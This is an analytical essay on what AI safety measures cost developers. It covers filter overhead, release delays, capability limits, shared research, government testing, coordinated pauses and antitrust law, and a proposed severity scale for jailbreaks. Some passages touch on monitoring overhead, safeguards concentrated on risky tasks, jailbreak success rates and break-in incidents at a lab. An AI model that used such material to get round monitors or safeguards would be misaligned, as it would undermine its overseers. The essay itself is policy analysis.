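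The drawback is the time between assessments. METR ran its first exercise from February to March 2026 and its second from August to October, so the two began about six months apart. If a model stays the best for a median of seven weeks, the best model would change three or four times in that period. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both released between the two exercises. METR tested Sol separately before its release, but its list has no such report on Fable 5.

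## Why the four forms weigh differently on adoption

Chip-hours, false refusals, weeks of waiting and missing skills have no common unit, so a developer has to convert them into money to compare safety measures. Suppose a developer sells 1,000 trillion tokens a year at $5 per million and spends $3 on computing for each million. It takes in $5 billion, pays $3 billion for computing and has $2 billion left for research, staff and profit. This markup is plausible. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that companies serving Meta's open Llama 3 models charged less than twice what the chips cost to rent, and outside estimates for GPT-5 imply a markup of about 1.5 times.

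### One developer, five bills

The table applies an example of each form of safety cost to this developer. It includes two examples of running overhead because the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell so much between 2025 and 2026.

| Safety measure | Form | Cost in the first year | Per million tokens | Per million tokens at half the volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research project | Fixed | $50 million | $0.05 | $0.10 |
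| Filter that adds 23.7% to computing | Recurring | $711 million | $0.71 | $0.71 |
| Filter that adds 1% to computing | Recurring | $30 million | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Two weeks without sales | Delay | $77 million | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Limit that drives away 4% of demand | Capability ceiling | $80 million | $0.08 | $0.08 |

For the delay and the ceiling, the table shows the developer's lost margin. If the developer has already committed to paying for the chips, it loses the revenue without saving on computing, and the two figures rise to $192 million and $200 million. Two weeks without any sales is a harsh assumption for a developer whose older models stay on the market, and the 4% figure for the ceiling is a guess.

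The ranking by cost changes over time. Over three years, the research still costs $50 million if it stays useful, and a single delay still costs $77 million. The 1% filter costs $90 million, the ceiling $240 million and the 23.7% filter $2.1 billion. A developer that looks only at the first year would therefore prefer the 1% filter to an equally effective research project, but after 20 months it would have paid more for the filter than the research would have cost.

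### Research costs and the size of the firm

The research is much harder for smaller developers to afford. A developer selling 25 trillion tokens a year has an annual margin of $50 million, and the research uses up all of it for one year. At 10 trillion tokens, the research costs $5 per million tokens in the first year, which is the product's full price. The 23.7% filter takes 36% of the margin at any of these sizes.

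A fixed cost mostly determines whether a firm can take part. A large developer can easily absorb a $50 million cost, while a small one has to go without the safety measure, use someone else's, or leave the market.

Once a developer has paid for safety research, it has no reason to charge more because of that expense. Serving another million tokens still costs $3, so a rival can't undercut the developer's price by skipping the research. But the rival has $50 million more to spend on improving its model.

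Part of a fixed cost is the work of fitting a new method into an existing training process, and some methods need very little of it. *Alignment Pretraining* describes adding synthetic documents to a model's training text, which requires no new algorithm or architecture and had only a marginal effect on general ability. Developers that could not afford to build their own version of OpenAI's instruction-following pipeline could still use a method like this.

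### Running costs and the price

The developer with the 23.7% filter can pay for it in two ways. It can keep its price at $5, in which case its margin falls from $2 to $1.29 per million tokens. Or it can charge $5.71, keep the $2 and lose some customers. If the price is p, the margin m and the extra cost Δ, raising the price is the better choice as long as it drives away less than a share

$$\frac{\Delta}{m} = \frac{0.71}{2} \approx 36\%$$

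of demand. The price rises by Δ/p, or 14%, so the choice turns on whether each 1% on the price loses the developer more or less than p/m = 2.5% of its sales.

*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, suggests that most customers are less sensitive to price than that. Expensive models such as Claude Sonnet were heavily used, probably because a few dollars of usage is little compared with the cost of an hour of a programmer's time. Hobbyists and automated pipelines were very sensitive to cost and favored cheap models. A company selling to programmers can probably pass on the cost of a filter, while one selling bulk text processing may have to absorb it. But the models in the study differ in quality as well as price, so it doesn't show what would happen if one of two equally good models became 14% more expensive.

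The pressure is greatest on the cheapest models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices in about May 2024, and that by early 2026 some capable models sold for $0.10 per million tokens. A filter that costs $0.03 per million tokens takes up 0.6% of a $5 price, but it would take up 30% of a $0.10 price if it needed the same amount of computing.

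#### A model of the provider and its business customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how a provider's pricing method affects both use and safety. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A firm loses money whenever its chatbot offends someone or gives bad legal advice. The provider and the firms can each pay for more safety training to make such accidents rarer.

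The provider can charge the firms by the token, or charge a flat subscription on top of the bare cost of computing. A charge per token makes every extra sale more expensive for the firm, so it sells less and uses fewer tokens. A subscription costs the same however much the firm sells, so it doesn't affect how much the firm chooses to sell. Economists make the same distinction between a tax on each sale and a lump-sum tax. Tsoy's contrast concerns fees for access, and he doesn't apply it to safety costs, but the same reasoning applies to them. A filter that raises the price per token would reduce use, while a research bill that the developer pays out of its margin would not.

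The provider also does more safety training under flat fees, because it earns more from them. It may still do too little. Safer models are worth more to the firms, but each firm bargains separately over its fee and keeps part of the gain. Under flat fees, and where the firms also do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider's training, as a share of the amount that would maximize the whole industry's profit, is

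$$\varphi^{\,1/(1-\rho)}$$

Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and ρ measures how well its training carries over to the firms' own tasks. If both are one half, the provider collects a quarter of the amount of training data that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but they can't because each firm bargains with it separately.

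Two other results concern who adopts safety measures. Competition between the firms generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider's return on safety training grows with the number of firms it serves, as one would expect of a fixed cost, so with enough firms it does all the training and they do none.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful, so his analysis doesn't cover false refusals or capability ceilings. The incentive he describes comes from customers who suffer the accidents themselves. A travel agency gains almost nothing from a classifier that blocks weapons research and would pay little extra for it, so developers probably underinvest even more in preventing the dangers that most of Anthropic's filters address.

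### Whether a 10% tax is too much

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike warns that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive, assuming that rivals start with equally capable pretrained models. For the invented developer, 10% more computing costs $0.30 per million tokens, or $300 million a year, which is 15% of its margin. Passing that on would raise the price by 6%, to $5.30, because computing makes up only three-fifths of the price. Leike treats a 10% tax as a 10% price increase, which is correct only if the developer also applies its usual markup to the extra computing.

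OpenAI reported that one safety tool took up to 16% of total compute in some launches, and it later estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. These figures show that safety overhead above 10% need not stop a company with a strong product. They don't prove that customers would accept a higher price, since OpenAI may have absorbed the expense and part of the monitoring covers its own internal work.

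Leike's claim is more convincing about quality. In the OpenRouter data, people paid a premium for better models and avoided some nearly free ones that weren't quite reliable. A noticeable loss of quality could well matter more to such customers than a 6% price rise. If extra computing can restore the quality, the developer has an ordinary running cost and a choice about pricing. If it can't, Leike is probably right that a modest loss would send many customers elsewhere.

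### Expensive safeguards for a few tasks

Leike's 10% applies to a tax on everything the model does. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* proposes paying a very high price on a small number of tasks instead. If a share f of the computing gets treatment that costs k times the normal amount, and the developer spends a share s on screening everything to find those tasks, the total tax is

$$T = s + f\,(k-1)$$

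In the post's example, a safeguard that multiplies the cost of 0.1% of actions by 100 adds 9.9% overhead before any screening. That is almost exactly the level Leike worried about, and it would cost the hypothetical developer $297 million a year. Limiting a safeguard to a few actions makes a hundredfold cost conceivable, but the overhead is small only if the safeguard costs less per action or covers fewer actions. A tenfold cost on 0.1% of actions adds 0.9%, and a hundredfold cost on 0.01% adds 1%.

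A developer could also pass the extra cost on to customers with risky tasks. A job that uses 2 million tokens costs $10 at the ordinary price and $1,000 at 100 times that price. A bank moving its main customer database might gladly pay that, though a hobbyist would not. According to the post, customers would probably buy the safer, more expensive agents for some of their most important work if companies offered them. But people buy protection against harm to themselves, so somebody planning a cyberattack would choose the cheap agent.

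Some risky tasks are easy to identify, such as work on new frontier models. In other cases, a company could redesign the work so that the dangerous step is small, much as firms give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and have everyone else send them requests. The post also suggests training ordinary models on the expensive agents' judgments, which would replace some of the running cost with a one-time cost.

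According to the post, concentrating safeguards on the riskiest tasks would fail if the danger were spread thinly over many tasks, but that probably isn't the case. Evidence from 2026 is mildly encouraging about whether laboratories can identify risky tasks. OpenAI's July break-in happened during a hacking test and its September incident during a training run, and both kinds of work would belong on any list of risky tasks. The evidence on overhead is discouraging. Training and testing use far more than 0.1% of a leading laboratory's computing, so no laboratory could apply a safeguard that multiplies computing use a hundredfold to all of it. It would have to pick out the dangerous steps within each run.

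### Delay and the length of a lead

A developer can't confine a delay to a few customers in this way, unless it releases the model to some of them first. A delay can also determine whether other safety spending pays off. Suppose that having the best model adds 25% to the invented developer's margin, or about $9.6 million a week. A seven-week lead would then add $67 million, more than the $50 million research project cost. If a rival's next launch ends the lead on a fixed date, a two-week delay shortens the lead to five weeks and reduces the gain to $48 million, slightly less than the project cost. If the lead lasted a year, the same delay would hardly matter.

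Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the fear of coming second to its extreme. Two rivals, which he mainly thinks of as the United States and China, race to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays I. The system works safely with probability π and is then worth V, of which the runner-up gets a share S. If it fails, both sides suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs for the leader and the follower are

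$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

Each side rushes once L exceeds F. The catastrophe appears in both expressions, so it cancels, and each side deploys as soon as V reaches

$$V^* = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\,\pi}$$

Suppose I is 1, π is 80% and the runner-up gets nothing. Each side deploys once the prize is worth 1.25. But if each side would lose 20 in a catastrophe, deployment is worthwhile on average only when the prize is worth at least 6.25. Between those two values, each side deploys even though both would do better if neither did. Increasing the loss from a catastrophe only widens this range.

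The result depends on the assumption that waiting doesn't change what the rival does, and it also depends heavily on S. If the runner-up keeps a quarter of the value, the threshold doubles to 2.5, and as its share approaches half, the reason to rush disappears. The market for language models is much closer to an even split than Tan's race, since a developer whose model loses first place still sells a great deal. A company tempted to skip two weeks of testing is under real pressure, but it has much less to lose than Tan's players.

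Tan finds that a secure lead makes waiting worthwhile again. A developer that can verify its rival is far from ready can take its time over safety. But verification can also do harm near the end, because a rival that sees the leader about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first.

### Ceilings and the customers who leave

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that each customer has a minimum acceptable quality and pays for a model only if it reaches that level. A small loss of quality across all tasks therefore drives away only the customers whose minimum was just below the old level. A capability ceiling that blocks virology reduces quality for that work to almost nothing, so nearly everyone who came for virology leaves, and a discount wouldn't bring them back.

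In the paper's model, the highest price a seller can charge is also proportional to the number of customers willing to buy. If the invented developer lost 4% of those customers, its price would fall to $4.80, which would cost it $200 million a year if volume stayed the same. The paper treats quality as a single number, so its model fits a block on one subject only loosely. Still, the result suggests that the $80 million in the table could be too low. That figure could also be too low because a drug company that wants a single supplier may move its ordinary office work along with its biology.

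A narrow capability limit, on the other hand, affects only customers who want the blocked subject. Customers behind the other 96% of demand pay the same price for the same answers, so a rival has nothing extra to offer them. This probably helps explain why Anthropic could keep its public models away from professional virology for months. A similar loss spread over every answer would have been far harder to sustain. The cost recurs every year until the developer lifts the limit, and it grows if the blocked subject becomes a bigger part of what people want from AI.

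### When the cost rises with capability

The hypothetical developer sells the same model all year, but real developers keep making theirs more capable. Cotton-Barratt describes the result with a "safety tax function", which gives the investment in safety needed to avert the danger at each level of capability, as a ratio to the investment in capability. A tax of 10% means spending ten cents on safety for every dollar spent on capability.

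He thinks four features of the curve determine how hard it is for developers to keep paying. Roughly in order of importance, they are the height of the peak, how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and the level at which the tax settles. Developers should manage fairly easily if the peak never exceeds 0.1%, but would need very serious coordination if safety ever required 1,000 times the investment in capability. He expects a peak in most cases, because at some point developers have to pay for doing the safety research as well as applying it. Each level of risk that people will accept also has its own curve. Where nobody knows how difficult the safety problem is, as may be true of AI, these curves lie far apart, and the same spending could turn out to be ample or far too little.

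Suppose three generations of models each cost $1 billion and need safety work worth 2%, 5% and then 23% of that, for a total of $300 million. A developer that spent a steady 10% on each generation would have spent the same total without ever facing a sudden bill. This works only if the early research is still useful later, and Cotton-Barratt notes that some safety work may be impossible to start before models reach a certain level. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how to split computing between safety and capability, finds that, within the technologies it tested, committing to a constant rule has little downside when safety work doesn't also advance capability.

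In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt guesses that the safety tax will peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat beyond the best human experts. If so, we can infer little about the size of that peak from the overheads measured in 2025 and 2026.

#### Cheaper computing and safety spending

Cheaper computing lowers the bill for filters and monitors, so one might expect it to lead to safer AI. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show that it can do the opposite. In their model, competing developers buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. The better a developer's performance compared with its rivals', the likelier it is to win a prize, and a disaster wipes out the prize for everyone. Performance p and safety s depend on the computing X spent on each:

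$$p = B\,X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β how quickly it pays off. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, so it corresponds roughly to the slope of Cotton-Barratt's curve. If a developer doubles its computing for both purposes, safety changes by a factor of

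$$2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$$

If α and β are both 0.5, doubling the computing raises s by 19% when θ is 0.5 and lowers it by 16% when θ is 1.5. Because s stands for the odds of avoiding a disaster, a developer that started with a 90% chance of safety would move to about 91.5% in the first case and 88.3% in the second. In general, when the competitors are alike, cheaper computing makes the outcome safer only if θ is less than α/β. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, but Astra's less readable reasoning is at least a hint that it is above zero.

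The model also shows how competition changes what a developer does with its savings. If one developer gets a modest discount on computing, overall safety may fall because its rival cuts back on safety to keep up. With a large enough discount, the rival is no longer a threat and the favored developer can be more careful. Even helping the more safety-conscious developer can backfire, unless its rival believes that safety costs almost nothing. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the researchers, adds that safety can be especially bad when one competitor is only slightly ahead, which describes the 2026 market rather well.

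These results come from solving the model numerically for many sets of values, not from proofs. Jensen and colleagues also assume a fixed prize and don't let developers leave the race. Their conclusions about small discounts are probably more useful as warnings than as predictions.

### When cost doesn't decide

The discussion so far has assumed that a developer adopts whatever gives it the most safety for the money. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains when that is realistic. The assumption fits a developer that takes the risks seriously but is in a hurry, and one whose valued employees can bargain for safety measures, perhaps by threatening to quit. Such a developer has something like a safety budget and spends it where it reduces the most risk. Cheaper techniques then lead to more safety. Safety also increases as the developer gets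 richer if extra progress becomes worth less to it, because it will then give up more of that progress for safety.

When the pressure instead comes from regulators, the public or employees with little knowledge of the subject, the developer chooses whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. Whether a measure is easy to explain and check then matters more than how much risk it removes. Redwood Research thinks these cases may be more important.

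Both odd episodes with Claude Fable 5 fit this description. The hidden limit on AI research affected so little traffic that it would hardly show up in the table above, yet Anthropic abandoned it within days because customers objected to the secrecy. The classifier that Anthropic added during the export-control suspension improved safety very little, according to the company's own tests, but it addressed the government's complaint.

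## Which costs can be shared, subsidized or spread

A developer can sometimes split a safety cost with rivals, have a government pay part of it, or spread it across customers through prices. One-time research is the easiest cost to share, because a method still works for the developer that discovered it after others copy it. Running overhead is harder to share. The chips that run one company's filter don't process another company's requests.

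### Research that everyone can use

Suppose a research project costs $50 million and would be worth $20 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $100 million, so the project is worth doing, but no developer would pay for it alone. If all five chipped in, each would pay $10 million. But each would do better still if the other four paid and it used the published result for nothing. Economists call this the free-rider problem. It arises when n developers would each gain b from research that costs F, and

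$$b < F < nb$$

Public money can cover some of the cost of safety research. In July 2025 the UK announced a fund of over £15 million for alignment research (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. The fund received more than 800 applications (Griffin, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, 2026), so it supported roughly one in 13. By December 2026 the first projects had been running for ten months at most, which is too short a time to judge them by their results.

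The £27 million fund is small by the industry's standards. It is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, or 0.7% of what Sevilla and colleagues estimate OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5.

Rivals also pool money directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had allocated more than $10 million in research funding in nearly three years. Even if the six companies had provided all of it, each would have paid less than $600,000 a year. The members also agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats, which may be worth more to them than the grants. Passing on a warning about a new kind of attack takes almost no effort and can save the other five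 companies from having to discover it themselves.

#### Why companies publish anyway

Companies give away safety research, including the classifier and probe designs that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published. They do so partly because a rival gains little in the market by copying a misuse filter, which doesn't make its product more attractive. Better ways of teaching models to follow instructions do make a product more attractive, so developers have more reason to keep such methods private.

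Recruiting can also spread responsible practices between companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Dario Amodei's account of how Anthropic does this. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi likes the dynamic but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

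A company may also publish safety research partly to protect its own sales. If a rival's model helped with a serious attack, a government could restrict every company's models.

#### Shared tests

Public tests let a developer check its model without building its own test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on December 1. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one from the company, which checks whether a model's refusals hold up against common ways of getting around them. The index also measures whether the model answers harmless requests, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

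Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, after which the test measures memory. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* avoids this by keeping its questions private and publishing the results, and by November it had reports on 78 models. On its test of jailbreaks for chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Figures like these make free riding easier to see, but they put pressure on a developer only if its customers or regulators look at them.

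### Testing and audits

Developers can share test questions and measurements of how long tasks take people, but each model still needs its own runs and analysis, so sharing removes only part of the cost of testing. Sharing also creates a risk, because if every developer relies on the same flawed test, they will all miss the same danger.

Government testing is one way to pool safety costs. During the suspension of Fable 5, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic then promised designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also offered technical staff to help with the tests, significant computing power, and evaluation tools that the government could use on other companies'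 models. These contributions would subsidize the government's testing, and other developers could benefit from the tools. But a government that depends on a company's staff and computing power may find it harder to be strict with that company.

Evaluators can also work inside a developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and the first of its three steps was for companies to accept outside evaluators in their offices. In November, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei asked for a law requiring every frontier developer to give such evaluators roughly the access an employee has, on the model of bank supervision. A US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would also place examiners inside companies, and notes that the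 Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories. Companies can share the standards and training for evaluators, but not the hours of an evaluator who works full-time at one of them. What an evaluator learns about good practice at one company may also be useful at the next.

#### Sparing small companies

An audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so a law that requires audits of everyone takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies. Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If an audit cost $2 million (an invented figure), each of these developers would spend less than 0.4% of its revenue on it. Without the threshold, a developer with $10 million in revenue would spend 20%.

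However, revenue is an imperfect guide to danger. A company that gives away a very capable open-weight model may earn little from it and stay below the threshold. Amodei's proposal applies only to companies at the frontier, which tracks danger more closely but requires somebody to decide which companies those are.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objects to such rules for a different reason. He argues that rules aimed only at laboratories that can afford large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and shut others out, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. A threshold partly answers this objection, because a new company pays nothing while it is small, but the company then bears the full cost just as it becomes a serious competitor. Tsoy finds a similar limit in his model, where a minimum safety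 standard increases spending on safety, but a strict one lowers profits and may drive a provider out of the market.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

Fable 5's suspension was partly a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was, and nobody had an agreed way to settle it. Security researchers have long rated software flaws on a common scale, and Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

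- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, or how many different attacks it works for
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

In the draft Anthropic published in July, the four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level.

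Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner can find the flaw.

By the same rule, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably have scored zero too, since Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale might therefore have saved some or all of the 19 days. But the government would have had to accept Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that rated a jailbreak of its own model as minor.

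The Frontier Model Forum took up the work on a common framework for rating AI jailbreaks and released version 1.0 in November. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it scores four components from 0 to 3, and that the Forum is accepting comments until December 21 and doesn't want anyone to rely on it yet. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework is meant to help developers decide which weaknesses need attention. It covers only cybersecurity safeguards, so a biology jailbreak would still have no common rating.

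### What a computing subsidy would do

Developers can share the method behind a filter but not the computing needed to run it, and a better method can be worth more than a subsidy. For the hypothetical developer that spends $3 billion a year on computing, replacing a filter that adds 23.7% to that cost with one that adds 1% saves $681 million a year. If a government instead paid half the cost of the older filter, it would spend about $355 million a year on this one company, roughly ten times the total funding of the Alignment Project.

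Such a subsidy would also weaken the developer's incentive to improve the filter. If the government paid half the bill, the developer would save only about $340 million by switching to the cheaper design. The government would also have to check which computing counted as safety work, and a company could relabel as safety work things it would have done anyway, such as blocking spam.

A general computing subsidy would be simpler to administer, but the developer could spend it on making models more capable. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, that can leave everyone less safe if the difficulty of safety rises fast enough as performance improves.

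A fixed grant of computing power for research avoids most of these problems. The Alignment Project offers up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the news site DIGIT, and the credits go to researchers who have no product to sell. The credits don't change the price of a token or how much anyone uses a commercial model. If the research leads to a cheaper filter, every developer's running costs can fall.

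Developers can also spread a running cost over their customers by including it in the price. Heavy users then pay more than light users, but a filter that adds 1% to the cost of running a model adds little to anyone's bill.

### Waiting together

A delay costs a developer less if its rivals wait as well. In July 2026 an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. Besides discussing evaluators, Amodei's September essay called for democratic governments and the industry to regulate the pace of AI together, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, according to Diario TI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

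#### When rivals hold back without a law

Companies can easily say they support waiting, so it matters whether they would wait if nobody forced them. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this with a model of two companies. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the more capable company is ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

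If the companies are level and both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep exactly to the speed of safety, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no risk. Racing together is therefore worse for both when the yearly risk λ that it brings is greater than the growth they would give up:

$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Fudenberg and Koh let the risk change over time, and λ is the constant risk that would be equally bad. If racing raised both companies' profits by 20% a year and safety moved at half the maximum speed, both would gain from pacing themselves if racing carried a risk of more than about 10% a year.

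Two competing companies may not pace themselves, because either could earn more by racing while the other held back. In the basic version of the model, where each company responds only to the current state of the race, only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, but racing remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

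Fudenberg and Koh's results are more hopeful than Tan's. Tan assumes that one company's waiting doesn't change what the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company can watch its rival and pause when the rival pauses, so both can hold back if the shared danger is large enough.

Secrecy makes this harder. A company that keeps new abilities hidden until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival knows, and the longer the lag, the more tempting this becomes. Lags of several months do happen: Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. Outside evaluators who could confirm what each company has in development would shorten these lags, a benefit largely separate from their test results. The model includes only two companies, however, and a third that ignored the pause could undo it.

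#### Agreeing on a limit

Companies that wanted to wait together would also need to agree on where to stop. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested setting the limit by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, where lower is better. Leading laboratories would agree not to go below a set score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models.

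Pachocki concedes that better reasoning can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity score, so a limit on perplexity alone would still let developers improve their models in other ways. The companies would also have to trust each other's figures. Pachocki didn't propose a first threshold, and Under30CEO reports that there is no binding agreement.

#### What competition law allows

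An agreement between rivals to slow down could also be illegal under US competition law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between competitors to limit what they produce is one of the clearest examples. Arguing that the limit makes people safer may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous construction.

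Loupia's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (2026) reports that US specialists were already worried, days after Amodei's essay, that a collective slowdown would break this law. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a claim that the four companies coordinated to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will probably find it difficult to prove harm, because subscribers still got several new models that autumn and it is hard to show what they would have had otherwise.

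The companies want an exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request "a ruse" and favor tightly structured safety talks instead. By November, lawyers were advising labs on how to limit the legal risk of safety agreements, as in Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

A company that decides by itself to wait isn't making an agreement, so Anthropic's six-week delay carries much less legal risk than a coordinated one would. But Anthropic has to bear the cost alone. OpenAI and Google both released new models in mid-November, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run. Neither had announced a matching delay, though the releases don't show whether either company had slowed its own training.

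A law that makes every company wait would spread the cost of delay without any agreement between them, and US law generally allows competitors to lobby for one together. Amodei's proposal would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), regulators could extend the period. As of December, the proposal existed only as an essay, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a trial.

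#### Rivals abroad

If a US law delayed the release of American models, part of the delay might fall on Chinese companies too, even though the law wouldn't bind them. They would have to wait longer for models to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely, for example by training on American models' answers.

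ChinaTalk expects that longer waits before release would preserve or even widen the American lead, because US companies would keep improving their models in private. Limits on computing or on automated research would shrink the lead but probably not end it. These are one analyst's estimates, and they depend heavily on how much of China's progress comes from following US companies.

### A common list of withheld skills

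A developer loses customers over a capability limit mainly when a rival sells the withheld capability. If all the leading companies withheld the same capabilities, a drug company that wanted help with a blocked kind of biology couldn't get it by switching to a competitor. The developer would still lose the blocked work, but would be more likely to keep the drug company's other business.

Anthropic's July post could serve as a starting point for a common list. It divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's filters are meant to block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power systems. They also block high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as writing exploits, until Anthropic can better identify who is asking. They allow many lower-risk tasks, such as scanning public systems. They block ordinary defensive work, such as fixing known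 flaws, only by mistake.

But part of this list depends on what other companies do. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. When a less cautious developer releases a model that can find them, Anthropic has little reason to go on blocking that work, so the list would keep shrinking.

A fixed list would prevent that, but if the companies wrote it themselves, they would be agreeing not to sell something, which would again raise competition law problems. A government could write it instead. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that US agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months, as they already have for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, and set the safeguards that each level requires. For now, each developer sets its own limits, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs for vetted security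 customers already cover much the same work.

Mistakes in a common list would also do more harm to the public. If one company blocks too much biology, a vaccine researcher can use another company's model, but if all of them block the same work, the researcher can't use any of their models for it without approved access. A US list wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so it would work best for skills that only American models have.
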